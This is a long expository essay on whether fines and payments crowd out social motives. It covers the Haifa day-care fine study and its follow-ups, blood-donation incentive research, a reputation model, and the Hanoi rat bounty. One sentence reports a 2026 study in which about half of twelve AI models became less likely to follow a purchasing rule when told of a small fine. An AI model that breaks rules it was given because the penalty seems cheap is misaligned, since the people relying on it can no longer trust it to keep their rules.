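For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six of the ten centres, chosen at random, posted a notice saying that parents would be fined NIS 10 each time they collected a child after 16:10. The fines would be added to the monthly bill, and the notice mentioned no other penalty. The money went to the owner, and the teacher who waited got nothing extra. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The other four never had one.

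These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four other centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

At the fined centres, parents went from being late for about one pick-up in 20 to about one in nine, so most still came on time. Late pick-ups averaged 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. The four centres without a fine also had a quiet first week, averaging 6.8, so the low initial figure may not reflect even a small deterrent effect. The fined centres averaged about 18.5 from week 9 to week 16, and cancelling the fine made almost no difference.

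Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten centres. All six fined centres had a bigger increase than any of the other four. If the fine had no effect, six centres chosen at random from the ten would have a 1 in 210 chance of being the six with the biggest increases. This calculation assumes the counts are accurate and complete. The study began with 12 centres, but Gneezy and Rustichini left out two because their records were incomplete. They do not mention in their note on the omission whether those two had the fine.

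The NIS 10 fine was small compared with the NIS 75 fine for illegal parking. Babysitters charged NIS 15 to 20 an hour, so it was a fair price for half an hour of childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention American day-care centres that announce a steep late fee at the start of the year and, from casual observation, have few late parents. A small fine might reduce lateness only slightly, but it still makes lateness more expensive, so something else must have changed for lateness to double.

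### What a fine reveals about the owner

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation still treats the parents as rational and selfish, but revises the account of their incentives. Before the fine, parents knew that the centre tolerated occasional lateness. They did not know what the owner would do if they were often late, and thought she might expel their child. The fine suggested that NIS 10 was the worst penalty they faced.

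Their model is a game that repeats indefinitely:

1. The owner is either strict or mild, with equal probability, and the parents don't know which. A strict owner can expel a child, while a mild owner can only charge a fine. Either can do nothing.
2. In each period the owner acts first. Introducing a fine or expelling a child costs her something.
3. The parents then choose how late to be. Each unit of delay is worth *v* to a parent and costs *f* if there is a fine, so a parent who is late by *d* gains (*v* − *f*) × *d*. The model assumes that *v* is greater than *f*.
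4. Expulsion ends the game and costs the parents much more than lateness could be worth.

In the equilibrium that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, parents are late by *d*\*, the longest delay the owner will tolerate before it becomes worth her while to act. Nobody exceeds it, because the owner may be strict, so she does nothing and the parents never learn whether she is. If she introduces a fine, they conclude that she is mild. The worst she can then do is charge *f*, which is less than *v*, so they choose the longest possible delay. Cancelling the fine gives them no reason to think she has become strict, so they continue to be late.

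As an invented example, suppose a late pick-up is worth NIS 15 to a parent and losing the place would cost NIS 3,000 in disruption. Before the fine, a parent who exceeds the tolerated level faces a 50 percent chance of expulsion, an expected loss of NIS 1,500 for a few pick-ups worth NIS 15 each. Once parents learn from the fine that the owner is mild, this parent gains NIS 5 from each late pick-up, after paying the NIS 10 fine, with no risk of expulsion. When the owner cancels the fine, the gain rises to NIS 15. A parent who values a late pick-up at only NIS 8 would be punctual during the fine and late after it. If parents differ in this way, lateness should rise again when the fine ends.

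The model explains all three results with one change in what parents believe, and the slow increase in Haifa is consistent with their testing how the owner would react. But charging a fine reveals that an owner is mild, so, oddly, a mild owner in equilibrium never charges one unless the parents have already gone too far. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that they introduced the fine in their study themselves.

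A more serious weakness is that the strict owner in the model cannot charge a fine. A real one might fine parents first and expel the child later. Parents in Haifa had to guess whether the fine was a warning of this kind or the harshest penalty they would face, and the model assumes they guessed it was the harshest.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest a simpler explanation. A teacher who is already waiting with one child loses little by waiting with two, so a parent does less harm by being late when others are late. A centre could therefore settle into a pattern where nearly all parents are on time or one where many are late. If the fine moved a centre from the first pattern to the second, cancelling it would not move the centre back. This explains why lateness persisted after the centres cancelled the fine, but not why the fine increased lateness in the first place, since a fine should if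 anything make parents more punctual.

### Buying the teacher's time

The rival explanation changes the utility function. On this account, parents had avoided being late because they thought the teacher was kindly doing them a favour by waiting, and they did not want to take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, her waiting became a service like the rest of the day's childcare, and they could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt. The utility function therefore treats collecting a child late as two different outcomes, imposing on someone before the fine and paying for care after it. Similarly, for Sen's dinner guest, taking the last apple was a different act from taking one of several.

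According to Gneezy and Rustichini, one norm involved is that people should accept free help with restraint but may buy as much as they want of anything on sale. This norm alone doesn't explain the increase, because the notice called the payment a fine. They therefore add the norm that a fine is a price, which gives the article its title.

It is harder to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. The teacher's waiting was free again, so the norm of restraint should have returned. Four weeks may have been too short for parents to readjust, though they had taken only two or three weeks to double their lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini add a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that using three norms to explain three facts may not look like good method, and ask for independent evidence that people hold these norms. Their own experiment with test questions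 provides some, since people did worse when paid a tiny amount per correct answer than when paid nothing.

The teacher who waited got none of the fine, which is also a problem for this account. A parent who had been punctual for her sake had as much reason to be punctual as before. Perhaps parents did not distinguish the teacher from the centre, or perhaps some welcomed an excuse, like the dictators who chose not to find out what their decision would cost the other player.

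Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data and the available theory cannot refute either account. The norm account is better known. CORE Econ, for example, teaches students that the fine "signalled that the situation was really more like shopping". The hidden-type model seems to me the simpler explanation of the Haifa figures, because it needs no separate assumption for the weeks after the fine ended. But Gneezy and Rustichini devised both explanations after seeing the results, so their fit with the data is weak evidence for either.

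### Rubinstein's criticism and the second study

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the result itself. Bryan Caplan quotes his criticism in the blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*. Rubinstein found the story hard to believe because, in his view, people in Israel rarely enforce rules, and he asked how Gneezy and Rustichini had collected the data. He reported that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He blamed Gneezy and Rustichini, the refereeing process, the behavioural economists who had publicised the paper uncritically, and himself, because he had known about the procedure and not written a comment. He also quoted an account of the study that wrongly described a single centre charging for each minute of lateness.

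Careless records would normally make a difference between two groups of centres harder to detect, rather than create one. But a fine could increase recorded lateness without changing behaviour, because staff need a list of late parents in order to bill them. Gneezy and Rustichini report that centres commonly wrote down the names of late parents anyway. Better record-keeping should also have produced a sudden jump in recorded lateness, and the extra entries should have stopped when the fine was removed. Neither happened. This kind of error therefore seems unlikely, though an independent check would have been more convincing.

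In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) reported a follow-up with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. The managers agreed that he could telephone them to ask about the study. It again involved ten centres, six with a fine of NIS 10 and four without, this time over 18 weeks. The researchers did not invent the amount, because the private organisation that the centres belonged to recommended that managers charge either nothing or NIS 10. One of the researchers also asked some randomly chosen parents whether the centres really collected the money, and they said yes.

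Late arrivals increased at the six fined centres and stayed level at the others. After the centres cancelled the fine, lateness rose further, and this time the rise was statistically significant. Both accounts can explain this further rise. In the hidden-type model, parents who value a delay at less than NIS 10 now find it worthwhile. On the norm account, people buy more of a commodity when its price drops to zero.

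The second study also recorded how often each family was late. Families that were often late before the fine tended to stay that way, whether or not their centre introduced one. At the fined centres, late pick-ups rose most among the families that had been late most often at the start. That fits the hidden-type model well, since those families had the most use for extra time and the most reason to worry about expulsion. The norm account could also fit this result. Although it might lead us to expect the biggest change among conscientious parents who had always been punctual, a considerate parent with an awkward job could also have been late often, and would have bought a lot of extra time once it was for sale.

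The second study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, and Rubinstein's access to the managers addresses part of his complaint. But the second study came from the same two researchers, who reported it in a note of a few pages and promised a fuller analysis. The note is also inconsistent about whether the fine began in the fourth or fifth week.

### A replication by survey

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with a survey. They recruited people on Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to imagine being parents at a day-care centre. Some read about one of two fines, and others about a measure that appealed to social norms. Respondents then said how they would behave and why. A second survey did the same for honesty in reporting income tax, because Gneezy and Rustichini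 had suggested that a crackdown on tax evasion might also backfire.

Fines reduced intended lateness and tax evasion. Respondents expected other people to react the same way, and they returned to their original answers when the fine ended. There was little sign that fines weakened their social motives, although they did respond to the appeal to norms. The fines also did not change their worries about unstated consequences in the way the hidden-type model requires.

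These answers count against the idea that people generally see a fine as permission. If the notice alone changed what lateness meant to parents in Haifa, people reading about a similar notice should have shown some of that change. But Metcalf and colleagues accept, with good reason, that a survey is not a field experiment. The Haifa result surprised people because nearly everyone expects fines to work. Survey respondents share that expectation and may simply have reported it. They did not have to leave work early to collect a child, and did not have weeks to find out what a real owner would do. Even in Haifa, lateness did not rise in the first week. Hypothetical and real choices also differed in Cameron's ultimatum games, where students rejected far more offers when the money was imaginary.

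### A French town that kept expulsion in reserve

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studies a fine that a town introduced for its own purposes. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, runs 32 after-school centres that close at 18:30. From January 2013 it charged late parents between €1 and €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on income, so the richest families paid €40 for an hour. It waived the fine for a first delay of up to 15 minutes unless the family was late again that year. The town also warned parents that it could exclude families who were repeatedly late, but did not say how many late pick-ups it would allow. An early draft of the rules would have excluded a child for a month after three late pick-ups and permanently after six.

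Late pick-ups fell by about 40 percent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The estimate for 2012 comes from the 11 centres with usable records. Those centres recorded 271 late pick-ups from January to May 2012 and 157 in the same months of 2013, although three of them recorded an increase. Staff probably left more late pick-ups unrecorded before the town began billing for them, so the true fall may have been larger. But Deschamps and Pénin had no comparison group, and other things may have changed between the two years.

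They point out that the threat of exclusion kept parents uncertain about the worst that could happen. In the hidden-type model, a fine would have removed that uncertainty. The town never carried out the threat during the study, so any effect it had came from parents' beliefs. This seems to support the selfish account, but the French scheme differed from the Israeli one in several other ways. The fine was larger and increased with the delay. The town spent a year consulting parents and staff, and its letter to families explained that lateness disrupted the staff's own family lives. Lateness was also much rarer to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pick-ups. Deschamps and Pénin conclude that they cannot separate the effects of the fine from those of the consultation.

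### Who gets the money

A laboratory experiment can remove the uncertainty about the day-care owner. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants accepted payment to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the payment but left a partner with extra work. The contract specified no charge for this, a charge too small to compensate for the extra work, or a charge in proportion to it. The partner received any charge paid.

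Average performance was the same under all three contracts. Kornhauser and colleagues then divided the participants by how much they cared about other people's payoffs. The charge made generous participants less likely to do the task and selfish ones more likely, and the two effects cancelled out. In another version, the charge went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and generous participants became more likely to do the task.

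The participants faced no owner who might be strict or mild, so the hidden-type model cannot explain why the generous ones slackened. Paying the partner seems to have let them feel they had settled the matter. This is the best evidence that a fine can act as a price, although the effect appeared only after the researchers split the sample. The result does not show that the same thing happened in Haifa, where the money went to the owner rather than the teacher who had to wait, lateness rose overall, and the second study found the largest increase among families that were already often late.

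Other experiments suggest that people care about more than the size of a penalty. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca, in *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*, told people who had signed up for an experiment that they would have to pay if they arrived late. Punctuality improved when the payment was described as a punishment, but not when it was described as compensation. Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, held the chance of detection and the offender's material incentives constant and varied only who received the fine. The fine deterred people more when the enforcers kept the money than when it went to society at large. Someone who cares only about their own money has no reason to treat these fines differently. Perhaps paying the person or group one has harmed feels like making amends,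 while paying anyone else feels like a punishment.

The label may matter too, which would be hard to reconcile with the norm that a fine is a price. In the experiment described in *Fee vs Fine*, people could take money and sometimes had to pay a penalty for it. Calling the penalty a fee reduced the total taken, while calling it a fine had no significant effect. Roughly the same number of people took more under each label than they did with no penalty. The two labels therefore seem equally likely to make some people feel permitted to take more, but "fee" was more effective at getting others to stop.

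Results like these are hard to interpret when announcing a penalty also gives information. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found that mentioning a small fine made about half of twelve AI models less likely to follow a purchasing rule, but the models also learned from the same message that audits were unlikely.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better field experiment would tell parents the worst possible penalty separately from the fine. After a few weeks of counting, a researcher could assign day-care centres at random to four groups. The two accounts predict different changes in lateness:

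| What the centre announces | If parents feared expulsion | If parents felt they should not impose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change |
| It never expels a child for lateness; no fine | Rises | No change |
| A fine of NIS 10, with no mention of expulsion | Rises | Rises |
| A fine of NIS 10, and it may expel a child for repeated lateness | No change or a fall | Rises |

The second and fourth groups test the two explanations separately. A promise never to expel anyone gives selfish parents the same information as the fine does in the hidden-type model, but puts no price on the teacher's time. A fine combined with a threat of expulsion puts a price on that time without giving parents that information. Parents might also take the promise to mean that the centre doesn't mind lateness, so the researcher would need to word it carefully and ask some parents how they understood it.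 About half a dozen centres in each group should be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Haifa.

The researcher could also give the fine to the waiting teacher at some centres and to a charity at others. If the norm account is right, parents should be late more often when they are paying the teacher. Selfish parents who already know the worst penalty have no reason to care where their NIS 10 goes.

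## Field experiments that pay people to do good

The fine in Haifa may have encouraged lateness by showing parents that nothing worse would happen to them. That explanation is hard to apply to a reward. Someone who declines to give blood never risked a penalty, so an offer of $10 can't reassure them about one. If they are narrowly self-interested, they should be at least as willing to give with the $10 as without it.

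Many economists and psychologists suspect that real donors respond differently because of crowding out, in which people become less willing to do something for its own sake or out of duty once someone attaches money to it. Crowding out reduces total donations only if the payment puts off more people than it attracts. If $10 attracts five new donors and puts off two, there are still three more donations than before.

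### Titmuss on paying for blood

The debate began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared the United States, which then relied mostly on paid blood donors, with Britain, where donors received nothing. He argued that payment attracts people who need the money and gives them a reason to hide infections and drug use, which makes the blood more dangerous. Many readers also think he claimed that payment reduces the supply by driving away altruists. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, deny that he predicted this. They say he thought that buying blood was wasteful and expensive, and that a market in it limits people's freedom to give to strangers.

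The claim about supply is the puzzle for the self-interested agent model. The model can explain the claim about quality, since a selfish seller with hepatitis has good reason to lie about the infection. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow were sceptical of Titmuss in the early 1970s, but health officials were more receptive. The World Health Organization recommended in 1997 that all blood should come from unpaid volunteers, although by 2006 only 49 of 124 countries surveyed had made this their standard.

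### A health check in Gothenburg

Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested the supply claim on students at Gothenburg University. Swedish donors must pass a health examination before they can give blood. The researchers randomly assigned students to three rooms and offered them this examination. Students in the first room were offered no payment, those in the second were offered SEK 50 (about $7), and those in the third could take the SEK 50 or give it to a children's cancer charity. The results cover 262 students, excluding existing donors and people who knew they couldn't give blood.

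| Offer | All who agreed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 52% | About a third |
| SEK 50 | 33% | 30% | About a third |
| SEK 50 or a gift to charity | 44% | 53% | About a third |

The fall from 43 to 33 percent could easily be due to chance. The fall among women was statistically significant, but with about 50 women in each room, it amounts to only about eleven people. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare men and women, and dividing a sample after seeing the results gives researchers more chances to find a difference that is due to luck. Niza and colleagues report that larger studies did not find the same pattern.

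The experiment also measured whether students agreed to an examination, not whether they gave blood, but most of these students seem to have been serious about donating. Three quarters of the people the hospital examined at those times came from the experiment. Of everyone it approved at those times, 78 percent gave blood within a year, compared with 60 percent in the county generally.

The charity option is the most informative part of the design. It returned women's willingness to its original level, even though it gave students no new information about what donating would involve. Of the 39 students who agreed in the third room, 29 gave the money to the charity. If the SEK 50 simply destroyed the satisfaction of giving, the option should not have restored it, because students in the second room could also have given the money away afterwards.

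### Gift cards, T-shirts and days off

The American Red Cross often rewards blood donors with small gifts instead of cash. *Will There Be Blood* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) studied nearly 14,000 of its blood drives and found that rewards increased donations, more valuable rewards increased them more, and the share of ineligible donors did not rise. The University of Toronto Mississauga's *Blood drives do better with incentives, says UTM professor* puts the increase at 15 to 20 percent.

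A substantial part of the increase came from donors who switched from neighbouring drives that offered no reward. Suppose a drive that usually gets 100 donors attracts 118 by handing out T-shirts. If eight of the extra 18 would otherwise have gone to a drive in the next town, the Red Cross has given away 118 T-shirts to get ten new donations. A donor who comes in August instead of September to collect a T-shirt adds nothing to the year's total either, though the earlier date may help during a summer shortage.

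The same three economists then ran a randomised trial with nearly 100,000 people, offering some of them gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. Those offered a card were more likely to donate, especially for the larger amounts, and they brought others along. Some donors switched from other drives or changed when they donated, so donations dipped briefly after the offer ended. Even after allowing for these shifts, the cards increased total donations.

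One result in the working paper *Rewarding Altruism* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim 2011) suggests crowding out. People who received a surprise gift card were later less likely to donate than people who received nothing. The published version, *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), reports that the incentives had no long-term effects. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis 2012) studied Italy, where employees who give blood can take a paid day off, and found that donors kept giving more often after they lost the right to the day off. If the reward had permanently damaged their motives, they should have given less.

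Two reviews published in 2013 reached apparently opposite conclusions. Niza and colleagues found seven randomised studies with 93,328 participants and could combine five of them. Offering an incentive multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. If 20 percent of people would donate without an incentive, about 23 percent would donate with one, with an interval from about 19 to 29 percent. The reviewers conclude that incentives had no impact, but the interval includes a large increase, so it would be safer to say that they could not detect one. Only one of the pooled studies offered cash, so the review is a poor guide to whether cash and gifts have different effects.

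In an article in *Science*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reported that 18 of the 19 rewards studied in the field increased blood donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, according to IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*. This count ignores the size and precision of each effect, and Lacetera, Macis and Slonim ran many of the studies themselves. However, it includes large datasets from real blood drives, which Niza and colleagues excluded. Neither review found that incentives usually reduce the supply of blood.

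Titmuss's fear about quality has been tested less thoroughly. In the gift card trial, about one donation in 800 was rejected whether or not the drive advertised the cards. Another study found slightly more rejected donations after an offer of a free cholesterol test. Both studies involved existing donors, while Titmuss worried mainly about new ones. The Red Cross also reduces the temptation to lie by rewarding everyone who turns up, including people it then sends home.

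Donors seem to distinguish between cash and presents. Niza and colleagues cite a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town, in which some said they would stop giving if they were paid €10 in cash, but not if they were given a €10 voucher. *Not all incentives wash out the warm glow*, by Costa-Font, Jofre-Bonet and Yen, found that people in 15 European countries who favoured paying donors were less likely to have given blood themselves. That association could mean that payment would put donors off, or only that people who already give see less need for it.

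### An honour card in China

Some Chinese provinces reward frequent blood donors with a card that gives them free bus travel and free outpatient consultations. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of shifting blood donation policy from gift to honour model*, used data from 30 provinces for 2012 to 2018 to compare the change in donations in provinces that had introduced the card with the change over the same years in provinces that had not. The card increased donations by 3.55 percent by the end of its second year and 7.70 percent by the end of its fifth, while the proportion of donors who passed the health checks stayed about the same.

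Only three provinces introduced the card during the study. BMJ Group's *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries* gives the dates as 2014 for Zhejiang, 2017 for Jiangsu and 2018 for Hebei. The five-year figure therefore depends on Zhejiang alone, and anything else that raised donations there after 2014 could explain part of it. The figure's confidence interval is also wide, from 2.42 to 12.98 percent.

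The honour card's free medical consultations are worth money, so narrow self-interest also predicts that people will donate more often to get them, though the card's name suggests that recognition motivated donors. The study is good evidence that a valuable reward need not reduce donations when it comes with public thanks, but it can't show whether the thanks mattered.

### Paid test questions and charity collectors

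In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that small amounts of cash could lower performance, a problem that presents and privileges may avoid. In one experiment, 160 people received NIS 60 for taking part and answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Some earned nothing extra, and others earned NIS 0.1, NIS 1 or NIS 3 for each correct answer. The NIS 1 and NIS 3 groups did best and scored almost the same. The NIS 0.1 group did worst, scoring significantly lower than the group with no extra pay.

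The middle-ranked person got 24 answers right in the group paid NIS 0.1 and 37 in the group paid NIS 1, according to a reanalysis by the economists Ondřej Rydval and Andreas Ortmann quoted on the research blog Decision Science News. Ability mattered even more than pay, since the best and worst performers within each of the two well-paid groups were 34 answers apart.

At NIS 0.1 (about three US cents) per correct answer, a perfect score added only NIS 5 to the NIS 60. People with no extra pay may have felt that the NIS 60 obliged them to try, while those paid per answer may have considered whether the next question was worth three cents. The tiny rate may also have led people to think that the experimenters did not care much about the answers. The first explanation adds a sense of obligation to the utility function, while the second involves a change in people's beliefs about the task.

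The other experiment involved 180 Israeli pupils, aged about 16, who went door to door in pairs collecting for charity. One group was unpaid, a second received a bonus of 1 percent of what it collected, and a third received 10 percent. Unpaid pairs collected NIS 239 on average, according to a summary by the consultancy Zviran. Paid pairs collected less, though the 10 percent group collected more than the 1 percent group. A pair in the 1 percent group would have earned NIS 2.39 between them if they had matched the unpaid average.

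Pupils might have worked less hard because they thought their bonus came out of the charity's money. Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024), in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, repeated the experiment with 245 pairs and told them that the researchers would pay the bonus. Pairs offered a 1 percent bonus again collected less than unpaid pairs. The researchers offered another group public recognition and told them more about the importance of the work, and this group collected more than both the paid and unpaid pairs. This is better evidence of payment backfiring than the result for the subgroup of women in Gothenburg, because the sample was larger and the task was real.

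### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

In the best-known survey on crowding out, reported in 1997, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that about half the Swiss residents they interviewed would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. When the interviewers added an offer of compensation, support fell to about a quarter. Mellström and Johannesson point out that the size of the compensation made no significant difference, which suggests that residents objected to payment itself rather than the amount.

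As in Cameron's ultimatum games, people lose nothing by refusing imaginary money, and here refusing also makes them look principled. In *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review for IZA World of Labor, Lacetera observes that studies showing harm from incentives mostly rely on what people say or on people who know that researchers are watching, while studies showing benefits mostly rely on the behaviour of people who do not know this. There are exceptions, such as the Israeli pupils, who really did collect less money, but the pattern is a good reason not to treat the Swiss figures as a forecast of what residents would do if offered real money.

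People's stated willingness to accept a burden can show what they consider a proper reason for accepting it, and how they want others to see them. It may also be a better guide to how residents will vote on a waste site than to whether people will give blood. A single resident's vote is unlikely to decide the result, so voting on principle requires almost as little sacrifice as answering a survey on principle, whereas a blood donor has to spend an hour at the clinic.

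### Payment and reputation

If people do good partly so that others will think well of them, payment can interfere by giving observers another explanation for the deed. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turned this idea into a model. In a simple version, a person who does a good deed gets

*U* = *v*ₐ + *v*ₘ × *y* − *c* + *R*.

- *v*ₐ is the intrinsic term, the value the person places on doing the deed. It is higher for altruists.
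- *v*ₘ × *y* is the monetary term, where *y* is the payment and *v*ₘ is how much the person values each unit of money.
- *c* is the cost in time and discomfort.
- *R* is the reputational term. It rises when observers think the person has a high *v*ₐ, and falls when they think the person is greedy, with a high *v*ₘ.

Observers can't see *v*ₐ or *v*ₘ, so they infer them from what the person does and how much they are paid for it. Anyone who gives blood for free is probably altruistic, but when donors are paid, some come for the money, and observers can't tell which.

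Suppose 100 people would each lose 10 points by giving blood. Thirty are altruists, with an intrinsic value of 5. The other 70 have an intrinsic value of 0, but 20 of them are keen on money and would value a $10 payment at 12 points. Everyone else would value it at 1 point. For simplicity, let *R* be 6 times the probability that observers assign to a donor being an altruist, let people who stay at home get 0, and leave out the penalty for seeming greedy.

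| | No payment | $10, if the altruists keep giving |
|---|---|---|
| 30 altruists | 5 − 10 + 6 = 1 | 5 + 1 − 10 + 3.6 = −0.4 |
| 20 keen on money | 0 − 10 + 6 = −4 | 12 − 10 + 3.6 = 5.6 |
| 50 others | 0 − 10 + 6 = −4 | 1 − 10 + 3.6 = −5.4 |

Without payment, only the altruists give, so observers correctly treat every donor as an altruist. With a payment of $10, the 20 people who are keen on money give too. Only 30 of the 50 donors are then altruists, and *R* falls from 6 to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The altruists gain 1 point from the money but lose 2.4 points of reputation, so they stop giving. *R* then drops to zero, but the other 20 keep giving because they still gain 12 − 10 = 2 points. The payment has reduced the number of donors from 30 to 20.

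A larger payment reverses the fall. At $60, an altruist gets 6 points from the money, for a total of 5 + 6 − 10 = 1 even if nobody admires them. The altruists donate again, bringing the number of donors to 50. This resembles the pattern among Gneezy and Rustichini's pupils, where pairs paid 1 percent collected less than pairs paid 10 percent, who still collected less than unpaid pairs.

The model changes the utility function by adding image to what people want, and it changes the incentive analysis by adding observers' inferences to the consequences people face. Both changes are needed to predict that payment can reduce giving. An economist who added image but assumed that donors would look just as good after the payment would predict that altruists get 5 + 1 − 10 + 6 = 2 points and give more eagerly than before. One who accounted for the change in observers' opinions but assumed that nobody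 cares about image would also predict that payment cannot reduce giving.

The reputational term also predicts that payment should work better when nobody can see who gives, because there is no reputation to lose. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in *Doing Good or Doing Well*, compared public and private giving in experiments and found that money was more likely to be counterproductive in public. The model also explains why the charity option helped in Gothenburg, since giving the money away shows that a donor did not come for it. Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation*, found a similar benefit at 344 blood drives in Granada, Spain, where a promise to help children in developing countries for each attempt to donate raised donation rates by about 5 percent.

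The explanation is harder to test if donors also want to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this motive, and it means a payment could spoil a good deed even in complete privacy. Asking people about their motives may not help either. None of the students in Gothenburg mentioned the offer of money as a reason for refusing, but Mellström and Johannesson argue that someone who gives blood to impress others is unlikely to say so.

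### When motives are already mixed

People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as others, so vaccination is weak evidence of generosity even without payment. Paying people should therefore do little to weaken that signal. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup derived this prediction from signalling theory in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* (2025), and in their experiment they found no crowding out for acts with mixed motives. Field studies of vaccination generally seem to support this, although Johnny Huynh and colleagues concluded from a 2026 priming experiment that vaccine incentives do harm intrinsic motivation.

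Mixed motives cannot explain all the cases where payment worked. People who give blood get little from it themselves, yet gift cards still attracted more donors. Perhaps donors see a gift card as a thank-you, or perhaps few people care what others at a blood drive think of them.

Farmers and fishers who are paid to protect the environment also have mixed motives, because many depend on the land or water they protect. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 conservation decisions in games. On average, payments increased conservation, and it did not fall below its original level after they ended. The reviewers warn that behaviour in such games may poorly predict how people treat real forests and fisheries.

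Payment can raise total giving even if it weakens some people's motives to give. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for this crowding out where giving more earned no extra payment. Each of 2,058 villagers in northern Senegal played two games. In one, they received CFA 1,200 (about $2) and decided how much to give to a local mosque, school or health centre. In the other, they received CFA 1,000, plus another CFA 200 if they gave at least CFA 200.

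Someone who gave CFA 600 in the first game kept 600. Giving 600 in the second game leaves the same amount, since 1,000 − 600 + 200 = 600. A person who cares only about the final sums should therefore give 600 both times. But people who gave more than the threshold in the unpaid game gave 13 percent less on average when there was a bonus, and the most generous reduced their gifts the most.

The fall was concentrated among people who played the game with the bonus second. Lancker and colleagues argue that if gifts had only been drifting back towards the average, the fall would have appeared in either order, and they conclude that the bonus reduced the satisfaction of giving. Another possibility is that participants took the threshold to mean that CFA 200 was enough. Those who played with the bonus first could have carried that idea into the second game and given little in both, so their gifts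 would not have differed between games. The order was also not properly random. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin, but 69 percent of participants played the game without the bonus first, probably because some interviewers skipped the toss.

### How often payment backfires

Crowding out appears to be common, but payment rarely reduces the total amount of good people do. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found many in which incentives interfered with people's other motives and some in which they strengthened them. Its definition of crowding out includes both incentives that do harm and those that work less well than they would on selfish people.

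In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort* (Steward, Macis and colleagues, 2026), 31 people decided whether to accept an electric shock in return for a donation to charity, sometimes with a payment for themselves. Payment made them more willing overall but less responsive to the size of the donation. A payment of $2 sometimes had no effect, while $10 increased acceptance. With so few participants, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a charity could easily overlook this kind of crowding out because it would see only that more people had agreed.

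The clearest cases of harm involve small amounts of cash, such as the 1 percent bonus for charity collectors. Harm also seems more likely when other people can see the good deed, when the deed has no selfish explanation, and when people are already keen to do it. On the last point, *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 university alumni. Drawing attention to an incentive worked better among people with little motivation to give than among those with a lot.

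A blood service that offers $15 gift cards to people who have stopped donating can expect more donations, though it should check how many would otherwise have gone to neighbouring drives. If a charity offers its unpaid collectors 1 percent of what they collect, it should expect to raise less.

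## Evidence from everyday records on bounties, taxi shifts and voting

A researcher who pays some charity collectors and not others can compare the two groups. Most incentives come without a comparison group, so researchers have to infer how people responded from records kept for other reasons, such as a city's tally of dead rats, taxi drivers' trip sheets or the list of who voted. These records cover real livelihoods over months or years and include responses that no experimenter would have thought to offer. But several things usually changed at once, so the same record can fit more than one explanation.

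### Rats in Hanoi

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China. Researchers had recently discovered that rat fleas spread the disease, and brown rats had infested the sewers the French had built in the 1890s. Some climbed out of the toilets in French homes. The historian Michael Vann, who pieced the story together from colonial archives, told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that Vietnamese sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt the rats, and that the city then offered a bounty to anyone who killed one. According to Vann's account in Gilbert (2018), *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked for only the tails and paid about a penny for each.

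The daily count began in the hundreds in April and soon often ran between 7,000 and 14,000. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the 21 June count at 20,112. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails on the edge of the city. They then found villagers farming rats and smugglers bringing them in from all over northern Vietnam.

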